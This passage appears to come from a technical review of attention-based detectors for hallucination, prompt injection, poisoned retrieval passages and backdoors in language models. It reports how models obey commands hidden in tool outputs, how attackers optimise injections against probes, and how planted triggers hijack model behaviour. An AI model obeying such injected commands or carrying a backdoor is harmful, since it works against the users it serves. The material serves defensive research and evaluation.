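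When the researchers penalised the classifier for using many features, it kept between 1% and 4% of them and was about as accurate. On GSM8K, 38 of the 6,720 features were enough for Llama-3.2-3B. Performance rose most as k went from 2 to 5. The highest-scoring token in a head is nearly always in the prompt, usually the start marker, but lower-ranked sinks are often in the answer. Most top sinks are special tokens, spaces, punctuation or words that mark the answer's format, so the detector is not measuring attention to the facts in a document.

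### The finding on value norms

The SinkProbe paper claims that its classifier, which receives only attention weights, relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors. If so, the classifier has learned to discount no-op sinks and rely on broadcast sinks. It can do this without receiving the value vectors because each feature belongs to a particular head, and a head may use the same kind of sink on most texts.

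The evidence for this claim is indirect. The researchers measured the length of the attention output at tokens that were important to the classifier's predictions, and calculated the difference between hallucinated and correct answers. They then compared that difference with how much the classifier relied on each layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, both peaked in the middle layers on GSM8K and NQ-Open, but they diverged in some other layers.

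An output vector's length depends on the attention weights and every token's value vector, so a longer output need not come from the sink. The comparison is also between whole layers, and a more direct test would compare the value norms of sinks the classifier uses with those of sinks it ignores in the same layer. The start marker is another difficulty, because it usually has a short value vector, yet the researchers report that its score alone is a strong signal.

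The researchers state that the association between attention sinks and hallucinations does not show that one causes the other. They suggest disabling attention heads or changing how sinks form to see whether hallucinations become rarer, but have not done this. Until someone does, it remains possible that sinks contribute to errors, result from them, or are just common on the kinds of question a model gets wrong.

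### How a detector can succeed for the wrong reason

A detector can score well by picking out the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, even if it can't identify individual errors. Suppose a test contains 100 questions about capital cities, of which a model gets 10 wrong, and 100 about dates, of which it gets 60 wrong. One head is active on dates and idle on capitals, so the first token's sink score in that head is low for every date question. A detector that flags every answer with a low score will catch 60 of the 70 errors and wrongly flag 40 of the 130 correct answers. Its AUROC is 0.77, close to many of the results above. On the date questions alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones.

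Heads in real models switch on and off with the type of text. One Llama 2 head, for example, is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. Sink scores from hundreds of heads therefore partly reflect which heads were active, and that may reveal the subject, difficulty or format of the answer. A detector built on these scores could still be useful, since it could warn that a model is answering a kind of question it often gets wrong. But an auditor could not use its alarm as evidence that the model had ignored a document.

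The results for Lookback Lens in the SinkProbe comparison support the same conclusion. Its ratio is supposed to measure how much an answer relies on a supplied source, but the detector did as well on GSM8K, which has no source documents, as on most of the other datasets. A model that neglects the wording of a math problem may make mistakes, so some form of the grounding claim could still hold there. The claim is harder to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

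The way researchers build a benchmark can also create a false signal. In MedHallu, a medical benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the example answers with access to the reference answer. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that a detector derived from those examples may pick up agreement between texts instead of hallucination. *Grounding Probes* (2026) raises a related concern about RAGTruth, a widely used set of labelled answers based on documents. The same labelling rules apply to its training and test examples, so a high test score can't show whether a detector has learned to recognise unsupported statements or only what those rules count as unsupported.

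In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a measure of how widely attention is spread in the first layer alone reached AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval-QA. The first layer has hardly begun to process the text, so its attention seems unlikely to depend on whether an answer is true. Length or wording could more easily produce these scores.

### New tasks, new models and hidden-state probes

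The main rival to these detectors is the hidden-state probe, a classifier that takes residual stream vectors as input instead of attention weights. The SinkProbe paper does not compare its detector with one or test it on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Chuang and colleagues did both for Lookback Lens. Their hidden-state probe used layer 28 of the same model. They tested both detectors on marked passages, each wholly supported or wholly unsupported, and on eight-token windows, which are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the errors in advance.

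| Text tested | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Hidden-state probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked passages | Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked passages | Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows | Questions | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
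| Eight-token windows | Questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | Questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

In the more realistic test, the hidden-state probe's AUROC was about 0.10 higher than Lookback Lens's on the task they were trained on, but about 0.08 lower on a new task. Lookback Lens scored 0.66 on the new task, so it would still rank a supported window below an unsupported one about a third of the time.

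Binkowski and colleagues also tested their Laplacian detector on datasets it had not been trained on. It scored higher than the other attention-based detectors in every pairing of training and test datasets except those with TruthfulQA, where all of the methods generalised poorly. But its score fell by a similar percentage to theirs, and some of the others did little better than guessing.

Hidden-state probes do very well when the training and test examples are similar. On HaluEval-QA, they scored at least 0.997, while the attention measure reached at most 0.941. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a score of 0.952 for a logistic regression on paired examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Nearly all of the signal lay along one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Neither result shows how well such a probe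 would do on a different task.

Moving a detector to a new model is even harder. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their matrices doesn't change what the model computes. The thirteenth head of one model therefore has no particular relation to the thirteenth head of another. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) computed a lookback feature for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04.

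They then used RAGTruth to train detectors on five models and test them on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six models served once as the test model. Their own detector, LEMON, gives the same result regardless of the order of the heads within a layer. It also uses the probability that the model assigned to each word it wrote.

| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen model |
| --- | --- |
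| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Word probabilities alone | 0.598 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

The hidden-state probe was unlikely to work in this test, because the entries of one model's vectors have no fixed relation to those of another's. Lookback Lens had done better in an earlier transfer from the 7-billion-parameter to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.782 on marked passages from a new task. But Chuang and colleagues had first run both models on the same texts and fitted a formula that converts one model's ratios into the other's.

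LEMON's lead comes partly from using word probabilities as well as attention. Its AUROC was 0.656 without the probabilities and 0.645 without attention, so attention helps, but only modestly. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied the trained detector to ten other models answering factual questions from memory, where it scored 0.677, against 0.538 for word probabilities alone. All its training examples had included source material, but it still helped when there was none, which is further evidence that such detectors pick up something broader than neglect of a document.

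### Models that take images and text

In models that take both images and text, a hallucination is often an object that isn't in the picture. Developers have tried to reduce these errors by strengthening attention to the parts of the image that already get the most. *When Attention Dynamics Matter* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these parts are often sinks with little connection to the question, so the usual methods amplify the wrong parts.

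PADE measures how much the attention to each patch increases from one layer to the next, ignores decreases, and averages the increases over all layers. A sink that holds a steady 0.50 in every layer scores zero on this measure. A patch that alternates between 0.02 and 0.06 scores about 0.02, although its attention is never more than an eighth of the sink's. In one layer, PADE then raises the attention scores of the patches that rank high on this measure and lowers those of the system prompt to compensate.

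On the hardest version of POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image, PADE raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75.9% to 78.5%. It also cut the share of the model's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 55.1% to 48.6%. Because PADE changes attention and the answers change, this is better causal evidence than any detector provides. But VAR, an earlier method based on attention within single layers, reached 77.4% accuracy and cut the share of descriptions with an absent object to 49.6%, so avoiding sinks accounts for at most a small part of the improvement.

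Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, keep the sink but change the information it carries. In one layer, while the model reads the prompt, they let the first token attend to the whole prompt instead of only itself. The token takes in a summary of the image and question that later tokens can use. Across four benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four models, compared with asking them to reason step by step. Most of the gain was on general and multi-step questions. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points in three of the models and fell by 0.4 in the fourth, so there is little sign that the method prevents invented objects.

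## Detectors of injected instructions and poisoned documents

Attention offers a more direct test for planted commands than for hallucinations. Whoever builds the prompt usually knows which tokens hold the user's task and which came from an email, a web page or a database, so a detector can compare the attention on the two parts. This comparison separates attacks from harmless text almost perfectly on short prompts, but it is much less reliable when an AI agent reads long outputs from its tools. Recent results also conflict on whether an alarm means a planted command is present or the model is about to obey it.

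### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues look only at the last token of the prompt, because the model starts its response from there. In each of a few selected heads, Attention Tracker adds up that token's attention weights on the instruction. It then averages the totals to get a focus score and flags the prompt if the score falls below a threshold.

To select the heads, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a random word. They made attack versions by adding a command to ignore the instruction and say something else. For each head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the attention on the instruction in both versions. A head qualifies if

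(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on average on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacks. With standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03, the result is 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12, so the head qualifies. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the result would be 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08, and the head would not qualify even though its average attention fell by the same amount.

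In Llama-3-8B, only about three heads (0.3%) qualify. On deepset, a public collection of injection prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.986 with those heads and 0.821 with all heads, so averaging over the whole model hides much of the signal. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark. Two text classifiers trained to recognise injections had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.75 on deepset.

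Attack prompts are also longer than normal ones, and any extra text can dilute the attention on the instruction. In Llama-3-8B, 83.5% of heads attended less to the instruction on attack prompts, as you would expect from dilution alone. But when Hung and colleagues lengthened the data without adding an attack, the focus score fell only slightly, so dilution probably doesn't explain the behaviour of the selected heads.

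Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the released code computes a different score from the one in the paper. It divides the attention on the instruction by the attention on the instruction and the data together:

focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data))

This cancels the share of any sink outside the two spans, such as the marker that begins the prompt, but not the share of a sink inside one of them.

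| Case | Beginning marker | Instruction | Data | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| The marker draws more attention | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| A line break in the data becomes a sink | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the line break receives 0.30 of the attention. If its value vector is tiny, the head copies no more from the email than before, yet the focus score drops as it would in an attack. Neither version of the score uses value vectors, so neither can distinguish this case from an attack.

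The code also had a bug. For most of the models, it added a second beginning-of-sequence token to the prompt, which shifted every later token by one position and misaligned the spans. Kawasaki and Lee fixed this and still got an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset, so the bug does not explain the original results.

### From short prompts to agents

Kawasaki and Lee then tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a bank account or a Slack workspace. Attackers hide commands in the data the tools return. The researchers counted the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They also used InjecAgent, another benchmark for tool-using agents, and LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on an email assistant. The table shows the average AUROC over the same five models Hung and colleagues used.

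| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on the same benchmark | Classifier over all heads, trained on the same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Hung and colleagues had reported that the same heads work across datasets. That held for deepset and largely for the emails, but on AgentDojo the detector did little better than guessing. Results also ranged from 0.39 in Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 in Gemma-2-9B. The AgentDojo figures are rough because memory limits restricted the researchers to 51 samples, split between training and testing.

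The classifier in the last column uses the focus of every head. It gives each head a coefficient

w = (μ_attack − μ_benign) / (v_attack + v_benign)

where v is the variance of the head's focus, and a small correction keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose one head's focus falls from 0.6 to 0.5 under attack, with a variance of 0.01 in both cases. Its coefficient is −0.1 / 0.02 = −5. Another head's focus rises from 0.3 to 0.4, with variances of 0.02, so its coefficient is 2.5. The classifier uses both heads, while Attention Tracker's rule always discards the second because its focus rises.

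That rule discarded a lot on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads did the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes and gave the user's task a larger share of attention when an injection was present. Such heads held 27.1% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets.

The 41.7% figure is not very reliable. Heads that did not respond to the injection would split about evenly between the two directions by chance, so noise may account for part of it. When Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled the training data, about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same direction. The analysis also covers only one small model. Still, the classifier reached 0.88 on held-out AgentDojo prompts for that model, compared with 0.44 for Attention Tracker with heads chosen on AgentDojo, so the coefficients as a whole are informative.

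Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure mainly to long, structured tool outputs. In Llama-3-8B, benign and attacked AgentDojo prompts had largely overlapping focus scores, and both were much longer than the deepset prompts. Attention sinks could also contribute, since the data span in tool outputs includes many line breaks and brackets. A researcher could check this by excluding those tokens from the data's attention total, or by weighting the attention to each token by the norm of its value vector.

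Training on all heads is not a general solution either. All-head classifiers trained on synthetic sentences or on one of the other datasets scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Attention still transferred better than hidden states, as it had with Lookback Lens. Averaged over every pairing of different training and test datasets, the all-head classifier scored 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75, and a classifier that used the model's last-layer vectors 0.58.

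### Present or obeyed

In all these tests, the detector has to tell whether a prompt contains an injection. For *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) also recorded whether the model obeyed it. They gave 2,000 attacks each to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, two open models from 2026, and had an AI judge compare every response with what the attacker wanted. Qwen followed 800 of the attacks and Gemma followed 569. The researchers then measured how well five detectors separated each group from 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format.

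| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at catching attacks that worked, but it did poorly on those that failed. PIShield and J-Lens had the opposite pattern. PIShield is a classifier trained on residual stream vectors to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and J-Lens looks for concepts such as "injection" or "fraud" that the model is ready to put into words. The other two detectors are the exposure probe, a classifier trained to detect whether an agent has just read an injection, and the role probe, which measures how closely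 the outside text resembles a system message in the model's internal vectors.

Gupta and Tembey argue that a model can obey a planted command only if information from the command reaches the position where the response begins. Attention Tracker measures attention from that position, so its score should change when the command influences the answer. A model that recognises a crude attack and rejects it may no longer be using the injected text when it begins its response. PIShield would still detect that recognition, which is strongest for the attacks that are easiest to reject.

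The overall AUROC of such a detector depends on how often attacks succeed, because it averages the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the share of attacks in each group. For Qwen, this is 0.40 × 0.949 + 0.60 × 0.691 = 0.794. With the same AUROC in each group, the overall figure would have been 0.923 if 90% of the attacks had succeeded and 0.704 if 5% had. The same detector can therefore look excellent on a model that is easy to hijack and mediocre on one where most attacks fail.

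The comparison also does not rule out that the attacks that worked differ from the others in wording or length. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made by adding a similar passage. These made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, or 41%, so the detector might partly be responding to the added passage. They made up only 53 of Qwen's 800, too few to explain the gap there. A cleaner test would sample several responses to each prompt and compare prompts that the model usually obeys with closely matched ones that it usually resists.

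Attention Tracker also flags injected instructions that the model resists. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested it on six open models with four tasks, such as translating a text or classifying its sentiment. They used six versions of each instruction, from a plain request to one that repeats the task after the data and warns the model to ignore embedded commands. The detector's average AUROC for the presence of an injection was 1.000 on every model. With the two strongest instructions on the sentiment task, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks, and Attention Tracker flagged every one.

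The attacks probably explain much of this. Qin and colleagues built theirs from 18 templates, each of which places an explicit command after the data and demands an exact string as the whole response. The clean texts contain nothing similar, and a command this blatant can lower the focus score even if the model resists it. Many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks are instead placed inside plausible support tickets or log files, where a command the model ignores may barely change attention at the last token, and therefore the score.

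Qin and colleagues also trained two logistic regressions that took as input, for every head, its attention to the instruction divided by its total attention to the instruction and data. The existence probe learned to predict whether a prompt contains an injection, and the breach probe learned, from attack prompts only, which injections the model would follow. The existence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

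The two probes also relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads per task, nearly all of which shifted toward the data under attack. The breach probe used 100 to 300, some shifting toward the data and others away from it. Attention weights can therefore contain information about both whether an injection is present and whether the model obeys it, and what a focus score measures depends on which heads it includes. Attention Tracker chooses its heads using prompts labelled only by whether they contain an attack, so its procedure does not determine which of the two it will measure on a new model.

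This helps reconcile the two re-evaluations of Attention Tracker. Kawasaki and Lee labelled AgentDojo prompts by whether they contained an injection. If their models resisted most of the injections, we would expect a low score, given Gupta and Tembey's results. Their lowest score is 0.636, somewhat above 0.57, but with 51 samples that difference could be chance. Resistance can be at most part of the explanation, because the all-head classifier scored 0.94 with the same labels. The injections had changed the attention weights in ways that Attention Tracker's few heads and single direction missed. Labelling the AgentDojo prompts by outcome and scoring them again would show how much each explanation contributes.

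A system that rejects every prompt with an injection also abandons tasks that the model would have completed correctly. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes give high scores. On the sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, this reduced the rejection of attacks that the model resisted from 100% to between 0% and 12.4%, depending on the instruction. At most 3.8% of all attacks succeeded and got past the defence. Results were worse for translation with Qwen3-32B, where the system rejected 22% to 38% of resisted attacks, and 6% to 19% of all attacks succeeded and got through. When attackers could see the probes' scores and optimise against them, the share that succeeded and got through rose from 0.6% to 24% in the worst case.

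BASIS also gives some evidence about sinks. It excludes the beginning marker and other formatting tokens from both the instruction and the data. On a reading comprehension task, Qin and colleagues compared the ratio with five alternatives, including raw attention on the instruction, which varies with the sinks. The breach probe's AUROC stayed between 0.947 and 0.953 across all six versions, so cancelling the sinks outside the instruction and data made little difference to a classifier with hundreds of heads available. None of the versions used value vectors, so the comparison does not show whether sinks inside the data affected the scores.

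### Changing the attention on untrusted text

None of these detectors can establish that the shift in attention causes the model to obey. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, provide better evidence because they change the attention weights and leave the model's other parameters alone. They label tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's formatting, and give each head a set of learned gates γ between 0 and 1:

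αⱼ = γⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₙ γₙ exp(sₙ)

The gate for token j depends on the head and on the labels of the current token and token j. Suppose a head gives a sink 0.5 of its attention, the user's task 0.2 and a planted command 0.3. A gate of 0.1 on untrusted text and 1 on everything else turns these into 0.5, 0.2 and 0.03. Dividing each by their total of 0.73 gives 0.68, 0.27 and 0.04. The gated attention in some recent models instead scales a head's output after the softmax.

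Training adjusts only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The model is rewarded on training examples for following the user's instruction and not the one in the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for Llama fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%. On AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more changeable environments, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

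Shilov and colleagues also tested a simpler change in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, reducing attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. They applied the factor before the softmax rescales the weights. The table shows the results on AgentDojo.

| Change to attention on untrusted text | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied by 0.24 in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% |
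| Multiplied by 0.09 in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Multiplied by 0.04 in every head | Below 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Learned gates, different in each head | 1.1% | 59.6% |

Attack success falls steadily as attention falls, which is good evidence that attention to untrusted text is part of how injections work. This is expected, since a model can't obey text it can't attend to. The last row is more informative because, with learned gates, the model could still use the tool outputs for its task while mostly ignoring the commands in them. Different heads must therefore contribute differently to using the outputs and following the commands.

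Most of the learned gates reduced attention to untrusted text relative to trusted text, but a minority increased it. To find out what the minority does, the researchers switched on each group separately and asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any injected instructions. The unmodified model reported 11.0% of the injections. With only the gates that reduce attention to untrusted text, it reported 3.6%. With only the gates that increase it, the model reported 28.2% and sent the email that the attacker wanted in 0.32% of cases, compared with 0.86% for the unmodified model.

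In some heads, then, more attention to an injected command can help the model recognise it. If one head's heat map shows high attention to the command, the model might go on to obey it or to warn the user about it. The compliance rates were all below 1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about which heads matter most for resisting attacks.

The experiment also does not directly test the heads that Attention Tracker selects, because the gates act on the whole model. Applying gates only to those heads would show whether the distraction effect itself contributes to obedience. The learned gates do separate some sinks from the text, since the beginning marker counts as formatting and gpt-oss's built-in sink term has its own gate. But a sink inside a tool output still counts as untrusted text, so closing a gate may also remove a head's way of staying idle.

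The defence made attacks harder but did not stop all of them. The researchers trained automated attackers by trial and error to write more effective injections. Adding the gates cut the best attackers' success rate from 99% to 1% on Llama and from 97% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b. With the gates in place, an attacker with full access to gpt-oss-20b needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

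### The variance filter for retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a planted document can change the answer just by stating something false. It may contain no instruction to compare with the user's task, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the retrieved passages with one another.

Choudhary and colleagues score each passage by adding up the attention that all the response's tokens give to the passage's most-attended tokens. They count the same number of tokens in every passage so that long passages don't score higher just for having more words. Their filter divides each score by the total for all the passages, then calculates the variance of the resulting shares. They observe that harmless sets of passages usually spread influence widely, while a successful attack with few planted passages concentrates it. In tests, the variance gave defenders a strong advantage in distinguishing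 clean sets from corrupted ones.

While the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and checks again, as *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes. This rule can remove more than the outlier. Suppose five passages have the shares below, the threshold is 0.02, and the remaining passages keep the same proportions after each removal.

| Round | Shares | Variance | Action |
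| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.043 | Remove the first passage |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.023 | Remove the next passage |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.014 | Stop |

The passage removed in the second round originally had a share of 0.20, the average for five passages. It became an outlier only because the filter had already removed one with a larger share. In a real system, the model might redistribute its attention after each removal, which would change the numbers, but a low threshold can still make the filter discard useful evidence.

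A harmless passage can also have a high share. If only one of five passages contains the answer to a question, a model that works properly should draw mainly on that passage. The shares could then look just like those in the first row, and the filter would delete the best source. How often this happens depends on the collection, so a threshold that works for questions with many overlapping sources may be wrong for questions with only one.

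Comparing only the retrieved passages cancels out the attention that goes to sinks elsewhere in the prompt, as the ratio in Attention Tracker's code does. Sinks inside a passage are a greater concern, because counting only the most-attended tokens will nearly always include them. The score leaves out value norms, so a passage with a sink can appear to dominate the answer when it doesn't, as in the variance arithmetic. Calculating the same shares from weighted norms would be a simple check. Removing the highest-scoring passage and seeing whether the answer changes would test its influence directly.

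### Attention patterns as signs of a backdoor

Attackers can also plant their instructions during training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model switch to a chosen behaviour when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. An investigator who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger, so a detector has no labelled span over which to add up attention.

The Trigger in the Haystack, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, uses a model's attention patterns as one sign of a backdoor. To find candidate triggers, its scanner first samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, relying on the model to reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training.

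*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that sampling step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. However, the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, and a model may reproduce a fixed phrase more readily than a style. The test also did not examine the attention pattern, so it provides evidence only about how hard candidates are to find, not how well attention identifies them.

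Using attention patterns to detect backdoors requires at least two controls. The first is a comparison with line breaks, markers and other ordinary sinks in the same text. These also draw attention from many later tokens, so a candidate trigger should stand out from them. Value norms would help to rule out no-op sinks, which add almost nothing to later tokens, since a trigger must add something to change the response. The second control is a clean model of the same kind, because a rare phrase might produce an unusual pattern even without a backdoor.

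Some backdoors may not produce unusual patterns. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that make models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch to another language. It compared the heads that the triggers activate with those that normally represent the output language, and found that the triggers use the model's existing language circuits. A detector that looks for abnormal activity could miss such a backdoor, because much of the activity would be normal for text in that language.

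Even a nearly perfect detector may not locate the cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also used features from sparse autoencoders to study backdoors that make a model switch languages. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But removing the features found in the attention and feed-forward outputs rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely produced it. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the switch, and activating some of them could produce it without the trigger. An investigator trying to disable the backdoor would therefore do better to start with the residual stream.
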